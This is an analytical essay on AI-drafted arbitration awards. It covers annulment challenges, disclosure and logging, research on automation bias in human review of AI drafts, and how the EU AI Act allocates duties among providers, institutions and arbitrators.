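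This arbitrator has delegated more than Jeanniot says he did, yet the award is much less likely to be annulled. The Montreal test therefore catches arbitrators who fail to check their sources, including some who may have done their own thinking, but misses those who check the sources and leave the thinking to AI. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asked how anyone could tell that an arbitrator had relied too much on AI without a glaring sign such as an invented case. Invented cases will become rarer in awards as legal research tools compare citations with real databases. That is an improvement, but it will leave the losing party with less evidence of overreliance to show a judge.

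Even perfectly accurate AI-detection software could show only who wrote the words of an award, not who made the decision. If an arbitrator decided the Buffalo dispute alone and asked AI to tidy up the prose, the software would flag the award. It would find nothing if the arbitrator accepted the AI's proposed sum and rewrote the reasons in their own style.

Speed is weak evidence as well. Fifteen days over Christmas was not long for a case as large as LaPaglia's, but an arbitrator can start drafting during the hearing and leave only the conclusions for the end. Parties also usually want a quick award. Even an arbitrator's admission of using AI may prove little if it covers only other work, such as writing articles.

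The evidence may also arrive too late. A former assistant could mention the chatbot a year after the award, when the usual deadline for annulment has passed. In *Move*, the losing company learned the truth about the chair more than four years after the award. The court accepted the late challenge because the company had been diligent and could not have known earlier, but not every court would be so flexible. A business that has already paid may also not be looking for evidence.

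In openly AI-led arbitration, the parties have agreed to let AI write the draft. Arbitration Matters concludes that this leaves very little room for annulment on the Montreal ground, because the procedure matches the agreement. Some room remains if the parties agreed to an AI draft with human review and the review did not take place. A party to an AAA case could then argue that it did not get the process it had accepted, but it would have to prove what the arbitrator did with the draft, which, again, it cannot see.

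### Would disclosure help?

An arbitrator who discloses AI use lets the parties check it. Laird and Riveira (2026) argue in *Considerations In Building Guardrails For AI Use In Arbitration* that arbitrators must actively manage and disclose their use of AI to protect their awards. Disclosure is much more useful before the award is issued. If Jeanniot had sent the parties his list of authorities beforehand, their lawyers could have exposed the invented ones in an afternoon, and he could have corrected his reasoning. A note at the end of the award would only have helped Osman challenge it.

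Disclosure also puts honest arbitrators at a disadvantage. If they report using AI for a chronology, the losing party gains a possible argument that it would have had no lead to pursue if they had said nothing. If courts treated every disclosed use as suspicious, arbitrators would have a reason to keep quiet. Sheehan's distinction between minor and central uses reduces that risk, but arbitrators who say nothing still have an advantage.

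Lawyers disagree about when the parties should set rules on AI. Mayer Brown prefers to discuss AI at the start of each dispute, because the technology changes too fast for a clause written years earlier. Arbitration Matters recommends dealing with it in the arbitration clause and reconsidering existing contracts. Mayer Brown is right about the pace of change, but parties already in dispute may refuse to agree on anything. A short clause that requires disclosure and leaves the choice of tools for later would meet both concerns, though the losing party would still have to discover any breach.

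### Logs and the secrecy of deliberations

A record of the arbitrator's work with AI could contain evidence that is missing from the award. Mayer Brown advises arbitrators to keep one, partly for their own protection. Jeanniot's account would be easy to test with a dated draft from before he used the tool, the request he typed and the list of authorities he received. If the draft already contained the full reasoning, the charge of delegation would look much weaker, but if the file began with a request to write the award, his account would not be credible.

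In the Buffalo case, a log might show that the arbitrator never opened the emails and accepted the first draft two minutes after receiving it. A log showing that the document stayed open for an hour would be less informative, because it wouldn't show whether the arbitrator was reading. The arbitrator might also have worked from a printed copy. An arbitrator who uses a private chatbot account controls the record and can delete it, but an institution that runs the platform can store the log automatically.

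The main objection to giving the parties these logs is that arbitrators must keep their deliberations secret. An arbitrator may test a bad idea before rejecting it, or write a harsh note about a witness and later reconsider. If every losing party could read such material, arbitrators might avoid writing down their doubts, or prepare a tidy record for a judge. On a panel of three, one arbitrator's log could also reveal how the other two had argued. Losing parties would have a strong incentive to request the logs in every case, which would make arbitration slower and more expensive for winners.

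Sheehan used the same secrecy to argue against delegation. As the Quebec Superior Court explains, arbitrators must not discuss a case with outsiders once deliberations begin, so that the award reflects only their own opinion. He warned that entering a case into an AI tool could break this duty, because the system might store the information and reveal it to other users. Some public chatbots do pose this danger, but his warning is too broad, because a provider can keep a client's files separate and agree not to train on them.

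The secrecy objection is also weaker if secrecy exists to protect the arbitrator's own judgment, because that is a poor reason to hide evidence that the arbitrator did not exercise any. Canadian law already accepts a version of this argument for public tribunals. In *Tremblay v. Quebec* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a court can lift the secrecy of a tribunal's deliberations if a party has valid reasons to believe that the process was unfair. An arbitrator's deliberations might deserve more protection because the parties chose a private process, but the parties also chose a particular person to deliberate.

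A party needs some evidence before it can ask for more. The construction company Ellis-Don faced this problem after an Ontario labour board ruled against it. The company had obtained an earlier draft of the decision in its favour and suspected that a meeting of the full board had improperly changed the result. It could not make board members testify about the meeting, and in 2001 the Supreme Court of Canada rejected its challenge for lack of evidence. The Buffalo subcontractor would have less evidence than Ellis-Don, because it would have only the award.

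One compromise is to disclose the arbitrator's use of AI but keep the deliberations confidential. The parties could automatically receive a short record of which tool the arbitrator used, when, and for what task, such as a chronology, legal research or a full draft. That would reveal little about the arbitrator's thinking. The institution could keep the prompts and drafts under seal, and a judge could read them privately if the short record or the award raised a specific doubt. An invented authority or a full AI draft that the arbitrator had not disclosed would justify that review.

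A judge with Jeanniot's file could have decided whether he had delegated the case or only the footnotes. The subcontractor would benefit less. Its short record might show a full draft dated before any of the arbitrator's notes, which would give a judge reason to open the file. But if it showed only a chronology, a judge would have no reason to look further and the email would remain missing.

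## Does a human signature show that a human decided?

In 2025, two American federal judges withdrew rulings they had signed that contained AI-generated errors. According to ABA Journal's *Who or what is to blame*, one order referred to parties and declarations that did not exist, and the other ruling attributed fake quotations to earlier opinions and to the defendants. A signature shows who accepted responsibility for a decision, but not whether that person read it carefully or worked out the answer themselves.

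Judges have long signed drafts that other people wrote. Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge in New York, told ABA Journal that most judges have law clerks write the first draft but discuss the case with them first, so the clerk starts with the intended result. The American Arbitration Association's AI process reverses that order, so the arbitrator may never form a view without the software.

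Experiments suggest that people catch most of an AI system's mistakes when they can quickly check each point against a source, but that wrong output still distorts their judgement. Nobody appears to have tested arbitrators on complete draft awards, so the evidence comes from law students, doctors, members of the public and trial judges.

### Why reviewing a draft differs from deciding

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. Anchoring is a related problem that can occur without a machine. People who start from a proposed figure tend to adjust it too little, even when they have good reason to reject it.

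Suppose the arbitrator in the Buffalo case would have awarded the full $40,000 after reading the emails alone. If the arbitrator first sees a draft for $34,000 and then finds the email of 3 March, the award might end up at $37,000. The arbitrator may feel independent because they corrected the draft, but seeing it would still have cost the subcontractor $3,000.

Experiments reported in *Inside the Arbitrator's Mind* found that arbitrators, like judges, are prone to anchoring. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists several studies of anchoring in judges. A claimant's inflated demand can have the same effect as a draft from the institution's own system, but an arbitrator knows that the claimant wants money, while the draft looks neutral.

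Some errors in a draft are also much easier to see than others. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) separates errors of commission, such as a misquoted source, from errors of omission, such as a missing fact. A reviewer can check a quotation against the original, but nothing in the draft shows what it leaves out. An arbitrator who has already read the evidence might notice the gap, but one who hasn't would have to redo the work to find it.

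Good writing makes careful checking feel less necessary. For *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), researchers gave AI models the exam for joining Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Members of the examining committee found "cardinal errors" in the models' judgments, and one comment was that the text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Newer models write much better judgments, which also gives reviewers less practice at finding mistakes.

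Quinn Emanuel acknowledges that "cynics" expect arbitrators to rubber-stamp the Association's drafts, but hopes arbitrators will be "extra vigilant" because they are part of an important experiment. Such vigilance is plausible for the first few cases, but Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that people's ability to override a system decays precisely when the system is good. An arbitrator who has approved 40 sound drafts has little reason to expect the next one to be bad.

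### Do reviewers catch the mistakes?

The closest legal experiment concerns default judgments, which a court can grant when a defendant never responds to a claim. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) first audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum awarded.

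They then trained 66 law students and randomly assigned them to review such cases with or without an AI assistant. Each student had 12 cases and up to ten minutes per case. For every legal requirement, the assistant gave a recommendation and a short explanation, with quotations the student could look up in the original file. Students with AI were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster. The table shows the share of correct answers on each requirement.

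| What the reviewer had to check | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim was in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance owed when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Who had owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor had agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
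| A valid sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Whether the sum requested matched the original claim | 90% | 93% | 91% |

On six of the seven requirements, students and AI together did slightly better than either alone, although the small advantage over AI alone may be due to chance. The students caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on questions that unaided students had answered correctly.

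These results are encouraging for human sign-off, but the task was much easier to check than an award. The students answered fixed yes-or-no questions, and a highlighted quotation often gave them the answer. An arbitrator has to decide which questions matter and how much weight an email deserves. The students also struggled to notice missing evidence. In the six reviews where the debt's ownership history was defective, both groups missed half the defects.

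Bauer cites a less reassuring figure from a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with AI help. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each read 200 knee scans twice, once with AI and once without, at least two weeks apart. The researchers counted an error as automation bias if the clinician was right without AI but gave a wrong diagnosis after seeing a wrong one from the AI.

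With AI, the clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, so automation bias accounted for nearly half of a much smaller number of errors. The AI led clinicians to correct 833 diagnoses and misled them on 132. But when the AI was wrong, clinicians who had been right on their own switched to a wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

The 45.5% figure does not apply directly to awards. A knee scan has a diagnosis that surgery or a panel of specialists can confirm, and the clinicians spent only seconds on each one. An arbitrator has days, and the parties may already have commented on the AI's summary. All 20 clinicians whom the researchers interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them, and this finding probably does apply to arbitrators. An arbitrator's sincere assurance that the draft had no influence is therefore weak evidence that it had none.

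Experience may not help much either. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) found automation bias even among very experienced radiologists. Explanations do not solve the problem. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a study in which systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by over 11 percentage points, and by about nine when the AI explained its predictions. A draft award always comes with an explanation, which is usually more persuasive than one that accompanies a medical image.

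### People can reject a wrong answer and still be misled

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether deciding before seeing the machine's answer helps. In their first experiment, 150 members of the public in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system also rated each case, and the experimenters made its rating wrong in the last one. Half of the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's rating, and half afterwards.

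In the last case, 66.2% of those who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the wrong rating. Those who had judged first then saw the AI's rating and had to confirm or change their answer. Many abandoned their correct answer, and only 43.2% of the group were right after this step, which was not reliably better than the 34.2% in the other group. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases produced the same pattern.

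Few participants simply copied the machine. In the first experiment, only 25 of 150 accepted its wrong rating, while many others moved to "medium". An arbitrator who changes a draft award from $34,000 to $37,000 may be making the same kind of partial adjustment. A provider that counted changed drafts as proof of independent review would count that award as a success.

The participants were not lawyers and had no professional reputation to protect. The experimenters also made the cases easy, which suggests the effect could be stronger where the evidence is mixed.

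Research on risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date, had already found some of this. As Agudo and colleagues describe, Ben Green and Yiling Chen reported in 2019 that people predicted most accurately when they made their own estimate before seeing the score and then revised it. In another experiment, Green and Chen found that people were more willing to follow high scores for Black defendants and low scores for white ones. Reviewers may therefore defer most when a draft confirms their prejudices. Unlike those scoring systems, though, an AI arbitrator also supplies an argument for its result.

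### When judges do well with AI, and when they might spoil a draft

In the largest experiment with real judges, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. The first received an AI assistant and training in how to use it, the second received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. In a district with a typical share of judges from the first group, courts resolved about 6.3% more cases a year. Appeals fell slightly, so the extra speed did not seem to lower quality.

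The judges mostly used the assistant for legal research and help with writing. Their training steered them towards improving and summarising text with it, and away from generating whole documents. The experiment therefore supports using AI to assist a judge who is deciding the case. It offers much less support for having AI decide first and a judge approve the decision.

A human reviewer can also make a correct draft worse. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated an experiment by Klerman and Spamann with the AI model GPT-5 in place of judges. GPT-5 reached the legally correct outcome in every test case, while the judges had done so in 52%. If those judges had replaced GPT-5's answers with their own, nearly half of the correct answers would have become wrong. But the judges did not see a draft, and a correct one might have persuaded them. The experiment also used questions with a legally correct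 answer, whereas many invoice disputes depend on how a reasonable person would interpret an email.

There is some direct evidence that people can make an AI's answers worse by changing them. On the last requirement in the Los Angeles study, students with AI scored 91% and the AI alone scored 93%, so the students' changes did slight net harm, if the difference was not chance. The clinicians did better, reaching the right diagnosis despite a wrong one from the AI in about 6% of readings and turning the AI's correct diagnosis into a wrong one in about 0.6%.

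So in both studies that allow the comparison, human review did more good than harm overall. That balance could change as drafts improve, because reviewers will have fewer mistakes to catch and more chances to make a good draft worse. If an AI system one day applies contract law more reliably than most arbitrators, human review will be harder to defend on accuracy alone.

### Does the signer just take the blame?

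In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human closest to an automated system can similarly protect the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame, even if that human had little control over what happened.

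An arbitrator who signs an AI draft is in a similar position. The arbitrator cannot inspect the training data or the prompts, but the American Arbitration Association tells customers that the human remains accountable. Agudo and colleagues describe the same imbalance elsewhere, in which people praise the algorithm when it is accurate and blame the human for poor oversight when it is wrong. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that the system can also change what a person pays attention to and how confident they feel, while that person remains responsible for the decision.

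The comparison with a car is imperfect because an arbitrator absorbs little of the damage. Awards are mostly confidential, and arbitrators can rarely be sued over them. A public judgment named the Montreal arbitrator, but most careless reviewers would probably never be named in one. In the Buffalo case, the subcontractor would bear the loss, and the arbitrator's signature would mainly make it harder to complain about the system.

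A named person with the power to refuse is still worth having. The parties can check that person for conflicts of interest. An arbitrator who notices that a draft relies on a contract from another case can reject it immediately, without proving how the error arose or waiting for the developer to fix it. Even a reviewer who misses many errors can stop an absurd result. Removing the arbitrator would remove that protection without giving the subcontractor any more control over the model.

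The reply works only if the human has real power to refuse. *Beyond Automation*, an article about doctors, warns that automation bias can turn a professional into a "procedural confirmer" of the machine's output. It argues that nobody can supervise a system without enough knowledge, authority, time, information and independence to challenge it. The Association's arbitrators have the authority, since they can rewrite the whole draft. But they have only five business days to issue the award, and they may know little about how often the system fails.

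It seems fair to hold the arbitrator who signs responsible for what a careful reader of the case file would have found. The email of 3 March is in the file, so missing it is the arbitrator's failure as well as the system's. A faulty prompt that subtly favours contractors across many cases is different, and the arbitrator's signature should not excuse the institution that wrote it.

### How to make the review real

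Most proposed remedies have had little testing. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* found that review articles generally present them as recommendations or design principles and do not pool evidence on whether they work. No experiments seem to have tested planted errors, minimum review times, logged changes or pay for people who review draft awards.

Requiring arbitrators to write down a provisional view before they see the machine's draft is the measure with the most direct support, from Green and Chen's results and the first stage of Agudo and colleagues' study. In the second stage of that study, however, people drifted towards the machine's answer once they saw it, so arbitrators should have to explain any move from their provisional figure to the draft's. If the two figures are far apart, a second arbitrator could look at the file, which is close to what Agudo and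 colleagues recommend when human and machine disagree.

The arbitrator should also base the provisional view on the documents themselves, since an AI summary can leave out the same email that the draft does. Reading the file first would use up much of the time that the AI saves. For a small case, a page listing a proposed sum, the main reasons and the most important documents might be enough.

Airport security services insert false images of weapons into baggage scans to check whether screeners are paying attention. An arbitral institution could similarly give arbitrators drafts containing deliberate mistakes and measure how many they find. The mistakes should include missing important documents as well as invented citations, because omissions are harder to notice. This is safest in training, with completed cases. In a live case, an arbitrator might miss a planted mistake and sign an award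 containing it, and even a mistake removed in time could already have anchored the arbitrator's view.

Indirect evidence supports giving reviewers more time. Los Angeles court attorneys spend about four minutes on each debt case. In a sample of 92 such cases, the court rejected none, although six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment. The unaided students, who had up to ten minutes, rejected 73% of seriously defective cases. But they also had a checklist and fresh training, so the extra time may explain only part of the difference. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based hiring, found that how thoroughly people verified the AI's output affected the quality of their decisions. A timer can't measure thoroughness, so a minimum review time would mainly stop approvals that were impossibly fast.

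A log of every edit would show what the arbitrator did to the draft, but the rate of changes is hard to interpret. According to Agudo and colleagues, officials in Catalonia disagreed only 3.2% of the time with a tool that predicts reoffending, although just 18% of the prisoners it rated high-risk went on to reoffend. That looks like excessive trust. But if arbitrators changed only 3% of draft awards, the other 97% could equally have been good. The log would be much more useful if it also contained the arbitrator's provisional view from before reading the draft, because it would then show whether the arbitrator moved from, say, $40,000 to $37,000 afterward. An outside auditor could look for such movements across many awards.

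Arbitrators could also be paid in a way that does not reward speed, but the evidence for this change is the weakest and rests mostly on reasoning about incentives. Under a flat fee, an arbitrator who spends six hours reading the file and finds the email of 3 March earns the same as one who approves the draft in 20 minutes. Hourly pay removes that problem but rewards slow work and makes small cases expensive. A compromise is to pay for a fixed number of reading hours in every case, and for more if the arbitrator gives a reason for rejecting the draft's analysis. The extra pay should cover only the additional work, or arbitrators would have a financial reason to disagree with good drafts.

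Warning people that AI can make mistakes has some experimental support. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that people adopted less of an AI system's bias when they were warned. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators already warns its readers in general terms, according to Legal Futures' *Arbitrators who use AI warned against "cognitive inertia"*. A provider could give a more useful warning by telling arbitrators how often its drafts have been wrong and on what kinds of issue, but it would first have to measure that.

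The other is to send the reviewer back to the evidence. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of a legal complaint cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. An arbitrator's screen could likewise show the original emails beside the draft and list every document the draft does not cite. The email of 3 March would be on that list, but the arbitrator would still have to open it.

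## Who carries the duties under the EU AI Act?

From 2 December 2027, the EU's 2024 AI Act will require companies that sell award-drafting AI systems in any of the 27 member states to test and document them, and to design them so that a person can overrule them. Arbitrators who use these systems will have separate duties, mainly to supervise them and keep their logs. Both sets of duties will apply even if a person signs the award, a point on which the Act is clearer than California's new statute. The Act is less clear about who counts as the user when an institution runs the system and an arbitrator signs the award, and about how far the duties reach outside Europe.

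### Why arbitration falls under the Act

The Act bans a few uses of AI, regulates most others lightly or not at all, and attaches its heaviest duties to systems it calls high-risk. Point 8(a) of Annex III, which lists the main high-risk uses, covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts. It also covers AI used "in a similar way" in alternative dispute resolution, which means settling disputes outside court. According to Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, this second category applies only when the outcome of the proceedings has legal effects for the parties.

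Neither passage mentions arbitration by name, but according to Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026), draft guidelines issued by the European Commission on 19 May 2026 removed the doubt about whether arbitration is covered. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give arbitration as the first example of alternative dispute resolution and note that awards generally bind the parties much as judgments do. Mediation is usually not covered, because the parties are free to reject a settlement. A scheme for consumer disputes is covered even if it binds only the trader.

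The Commission wrote its examples for courts but says they also apply to dispute resolution outside court. One example, a system that drafts small-claims decisions from structured case data and legal templates, closely resembles the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) product.

| What the AI does | Treatment in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Drafts a decision or its reasons | High-risk |
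| Finds precedents and suggests how they apply to the facts | High-risk |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence without evaluating it | Not high-risk |
| Transcribes a hearing | Not high-risk |
| Improves the style of a decision that a judge has written | Exempt |
| Compares a judge's draft with the file and points out facts it does not address | Exempt |

The exemption for chronology tools is the weak point in this list. A timeline that omits the email of 3 March could change the result, yet the guidelines treat a tool that produces timelines as a way of organising documents. The AAA could not split up its own system to use this exemption, because the Commission assesses connected parts as a whole if their combined output influences the decision. But an arbitrator who buys a separate chronology tool would have no high-risk duties. The last exemption is more helpful, since it lets arbitrators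 who have written their own draft then use a tool that might detect the missing email.

The guidelines are not binding. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that national authorities are expected to follow the European Commission's approach. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

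### What human review changes

Under paragraph 70 of the draft, human involvement does not affect whether a use counts as high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose. Under the next paragraph, a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The human's role matters only if it helps to show that the AI does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task or polishing finished human work.

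The order of work therefore matters legally. The system is exempt if the arbitrator decides the Buffalo dispute, writes the reasons and then asks AI to improve the prose. If the AI writes the first draft, the system is high-risk, however carefully the arbitrator edits it. The experiments on anchoring support this distinction, since people who saw the machine's answer first did worse than those who made their own judgment first.

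The wording covers full automation less clearly, because a system that decides alone does not obviously "assist" anyone, though it would be strange if a provider could avoid the Act by removing the arbitrator. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight. The owner of a service like Arbitrus.ai, whose rules let the company skip human review, would have to explain how the service met that requirement. The owner could argue that monitoring the system is enough, because Article 14 does not expressly require a person to approve each decision. Recital 61 says that final decision-making must remain human, but that sentence concerns judges, and a recital does not create a duty by itself.

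### What the provider owes

A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. The AAA would be the provider of its AI arbitrator if it offered the service in the EU, even though McKinsey's QuantumBlack helped to build it.

The provider must first set up a risk management system. Under Article 9, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them through design, and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The AAA has not published an acceptable error rate for its drafts. Under the Act it would have to set such a threshold before launch, although it could keep the figure from its customers.

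Article 10 requires training data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. This standard is demanding for a system trained on past awards. The provider would at least have to look for biases, such as a tendency to favour main contractors over subcontractors, if they could affect fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

The system must also record events automatically so that someone can later trace how it operated. Article 14 requires a design that helps the person overseeing the system stay aware of automation bias and lets that person disregard or reverse the output. An arbitrator's power to rewrite the draft meets the requirement for human control over the output, but showing the arbitrator a finished award before they have formed a view arguably does little to keep them aware of automation bias.

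Before launch, the provider must check that the system meets all these requirements, a process called a conformity assessment. Article 43 lets providers of dispute-resolution systems do this assessment themselves. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. A provider that considers its system exempt still has to document its reasons and register. An authority can ask for the documents, but no outsider has to review any draft awards before customers start receiving them.

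### What the arbitrator owes

A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. Wolters Kluwer's article treats arbitrators as deployers. Under Article 26, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor how the system works, and report serious risks. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

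Six months is longer than the usual three-month deadline for seeking annulment under the Model Law, so the log should still exist when a party makes an ordinary challenge. It could be gone if evidence of a problem emerges years later, as it did in *Move v. Citigroup*. The Act gives the parties no general right to read the logs.

Arbitrators who use an ordinary chatbot may face far heavier duties. Migliorini and Ilhão Moreira (2025), in *Clashing Frameworks*, argue that an arbitrator who uses one for the core of a decision could become its provider under Article 25, because that use gives a general tool a new, high-risk purpose. The arbitrator would then need to document the system and ensure the quality of its data, which is hardly possible without seeing how the chatbot was trained.

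The chatbot's maker might owe none of the high-risk duties. The Commission's draft classifies a system by the purpose its provider declares, and a company that does not promote its chatbot for deciding cases has not declared that purpose. If both readings are right, almost all the duties fall on the arbitrator. That might deter careful arbitrators, but it would do less to deter someone who pastes a file into a chatbot and tells nobody. Migliorini and Ilhão Moreira point out that the award and the case record may show no sign that AI was used.

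### A right to an explanation

Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output has a right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In arbitration, the deployer would normally be the arbitrator. The AAA's rules contain nothing comparable.

If the Buffalo dispute had arisen between two firms in Lyon, the subcontractor could ask what the AI did. The arbitrator might truthfully answer that it drafted the award, relying on the inspection report. That answer could alert the subcontractor to the missing email, but Article 86 would not reopen the case.

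The right also has limits that could exclude the subcontractor. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A losing party could point to its right to a fair hearing, but the Act does not define "affected person", and it is unclear whether a company can be one.

Migliorini and Ilhão Moreira read Article 86 as requiring arbitrators to disclose their use of high-risk AI. But the wording gives only a right to obtain an explanation, and a party that does not know about the AI has no reason to ask for one. Article 26 separately requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. That duty covers only natural persons, so it would benefit a consumer but probably not a three-person electrical company.

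### Who enforces the duties

Article 74 requires each member state to assign enforcement for AI used in justice to its data protection authority or another body with comparable independence. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain. The authority can demand documents, order corrections and take a system off the market, but it cannot change an award.

The EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, has a smaller role. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act last summer, gives the Office exclusive power over systems built on a general-purpose model if the same corporate group makes both. The Office might therefore supervise a large AI developer that sold its own AI arbitrator, although the amendment leaves some fields to national authorities. An independent arbitrator using the product would remain under national supervision.

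Article 74 also forbids the authorities to interfere with judicial authorities acting in their judicial capacity, but it does not mention arbitrators. Neither the Act nor the guidelines settle whether an authority may ask for an arbitrator's logs during deliberations.

Breaches of the main provider and deployer duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Migliorini and Ilhão Moreira warn that such fines could be unsustainable for individual arbitrators. Article 99 reduces this risk by applying the lower of the two limits to small and medium-sized businesses. A self-employed arbitrator who earns €200,000 a year probably qualifies, and would then face a maximum fine of €6,000 for a breach.

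The 2024 text does not list Article 86 among the duties that carry these fines, so the penalty for refusing an explanation may depend on national law. Any fine goes to public funds, so a party that wants compensation has to rely on other law, such as the EU's product liability rules.

### Is the institution responsible?

The Commission's draft includes commercial arbitration institutions among the "ADR bodies" whose AI systems can be high-risk. Sixteen organisations objected in the SCC Arbitration Institute's *Joint submission of international arbitration institutions* (2026), dated 23 July. They argued that they administer cases but do not decide them, so the draft could place the duties on the "wrong actor". They compared themselves with court administrators, whom the Commission leaves out. The signatories include the ICC's court, the London Court of International Arbitration and the AAA's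 international arm.

They asked the Commission to apply the high-risk label to AI that arbitrators use, or that others use on their behalf, to decide a case, but not to the institutions' administrative software. The request is reasonable but may change little. Calling an institution an ADR body does not by itself make it a provider or deployer, because the Act defines those roles separately. Software that schedules hearings is already not high-risk, since it does not interpret facts or law.

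Administering and deciding are also harder to separate than the letter suggests. Institutions rule on challenges to arbitrators, and some make an initial check of whether an arbitration agreement exists. The Commission says that software for assigning cases to judges may need different treatment if it also assesses whether a court has jurisdiction. An institution that used AI to check for an arbitration agreement would likewise be doing more than administrative work.

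Barry Appleton, an arbitration practitioner who teaches at New York Law School, supported the institutions' request but added a case that their letter does not discuss. In *The application of Annex III, point 8(a) to international arbitration*, Appleton (2026) told the Commission on 17 July that an institution can build a system that itself does the work of deciding, which makes the institution the provider and the human who adopts the output the deployer. Appleton cites the AAA's AI arbitrator as an example and praises its use of human review, but warns that a rule based on the label "institution" could accidentally exempt it.

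The letter's wording would not exempt the AAA's system, because an arbitrator uses it to decide a case. But the letter's general description of institutions does not fit the AAA well, since the AAA also shapes how its system analyses each case. Appleton's first conclusion, that such an institution is a provider, follows directly from the Act's definition.

The second conclusion is less certain. The AAA runs the platform, assigns the case to it and probably stores the logs, so it may be using the system under its own authority as well. The duty to choose competent people for oversight also suits the AAA better than the arbitrator, who would otherwise be appointing and assessing themselves. If both were treated as deployers, the AAA would answer for training, time limits and records, and the arbitrator for reading the file, which would match what each controls. The Commission's draft does not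 address this kind of shared use.

### One arbitrator in Dublin

The Act covers deployers in the EU, and providers and deployers elsewhere if the AI system's output "is used in the Union". It does not mention the seat of an arbitration. *The Deadline Moved. Six Things Did Not* (Appleton, 2026) describes an arbitration between a Delaware company and a Texas company, with New York as the seat. Everything about the case is American except that one of the three arbitrators lives in Dublin.

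Suppose that this happens in 2028 and that all three arbitrators use an AI tool that proposes how the law applies to the facts.

| Who | Likely duties | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| The arbitrator in Dublin | Those of a deployer: competent oversight, monitoring and logs | Whether they extend to the panel's joint deliberations |
| The two arbitrators in New York | None merely because of their colleague's address | Whether their AI output is "used in the Union" when the colleague relies on it in Dublin |
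| The tool's maker | Those of a provider, if it sells the tool in the EU | Whether they also apply if it sells only in the United States and one arbitrator logs in from Dublin |
| The institution | None for scheduling and similar services; those of a provider if it built the tool | Whether it is also a deployer |
| The panel's secretary | None for formatting or transcription | Who answers if the secretary uses AI for legal analysis |
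| The two companies and their lawyers | None for AI they use to prepare their arguments | Whether a company outside the EU can demand an explanation |

An Irish authority could fine the Dublin arbitrator for poor oversight, but the two companies with money at stake may have no right to an explanation, because the Act applies to affected persons "located in the Union".

Appleton wants the Commission to confirm that an arbitrator's residence or place of business, not the seat of the arbitration, determines whether they are a deployer in the EU. The proposal fits the Act's text and is easy to apply. Migliorini and Ilhão Moreira think a seat in the EU could still bring foreign arbitrators under the Act, on the theory that the output is used where the arbitration legally takes place. Under that theory, three New York arbitrators deciding a case seated in Paris would be covered even if they worked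 entirely from New York.

Enforcement creates a harder problem. If the losing company has a bank account in Frankfurt, the winner might take the award to a German court. In the letter to the Commission, Appleton argued that AI output is used in the EU if it materially shaped reasoning that someone relies on or enforces there. Eleven days later, Appleton described the question as arguable for a New York arbitrator. The broad reading is hard to apply because arbitrators often cannot know where the winner will enforce the award, so their duties could depend on a bank account that nobody mentioned during the case. Recital 22 of the Act refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, which suggests that unforeseen enforcement should not count.

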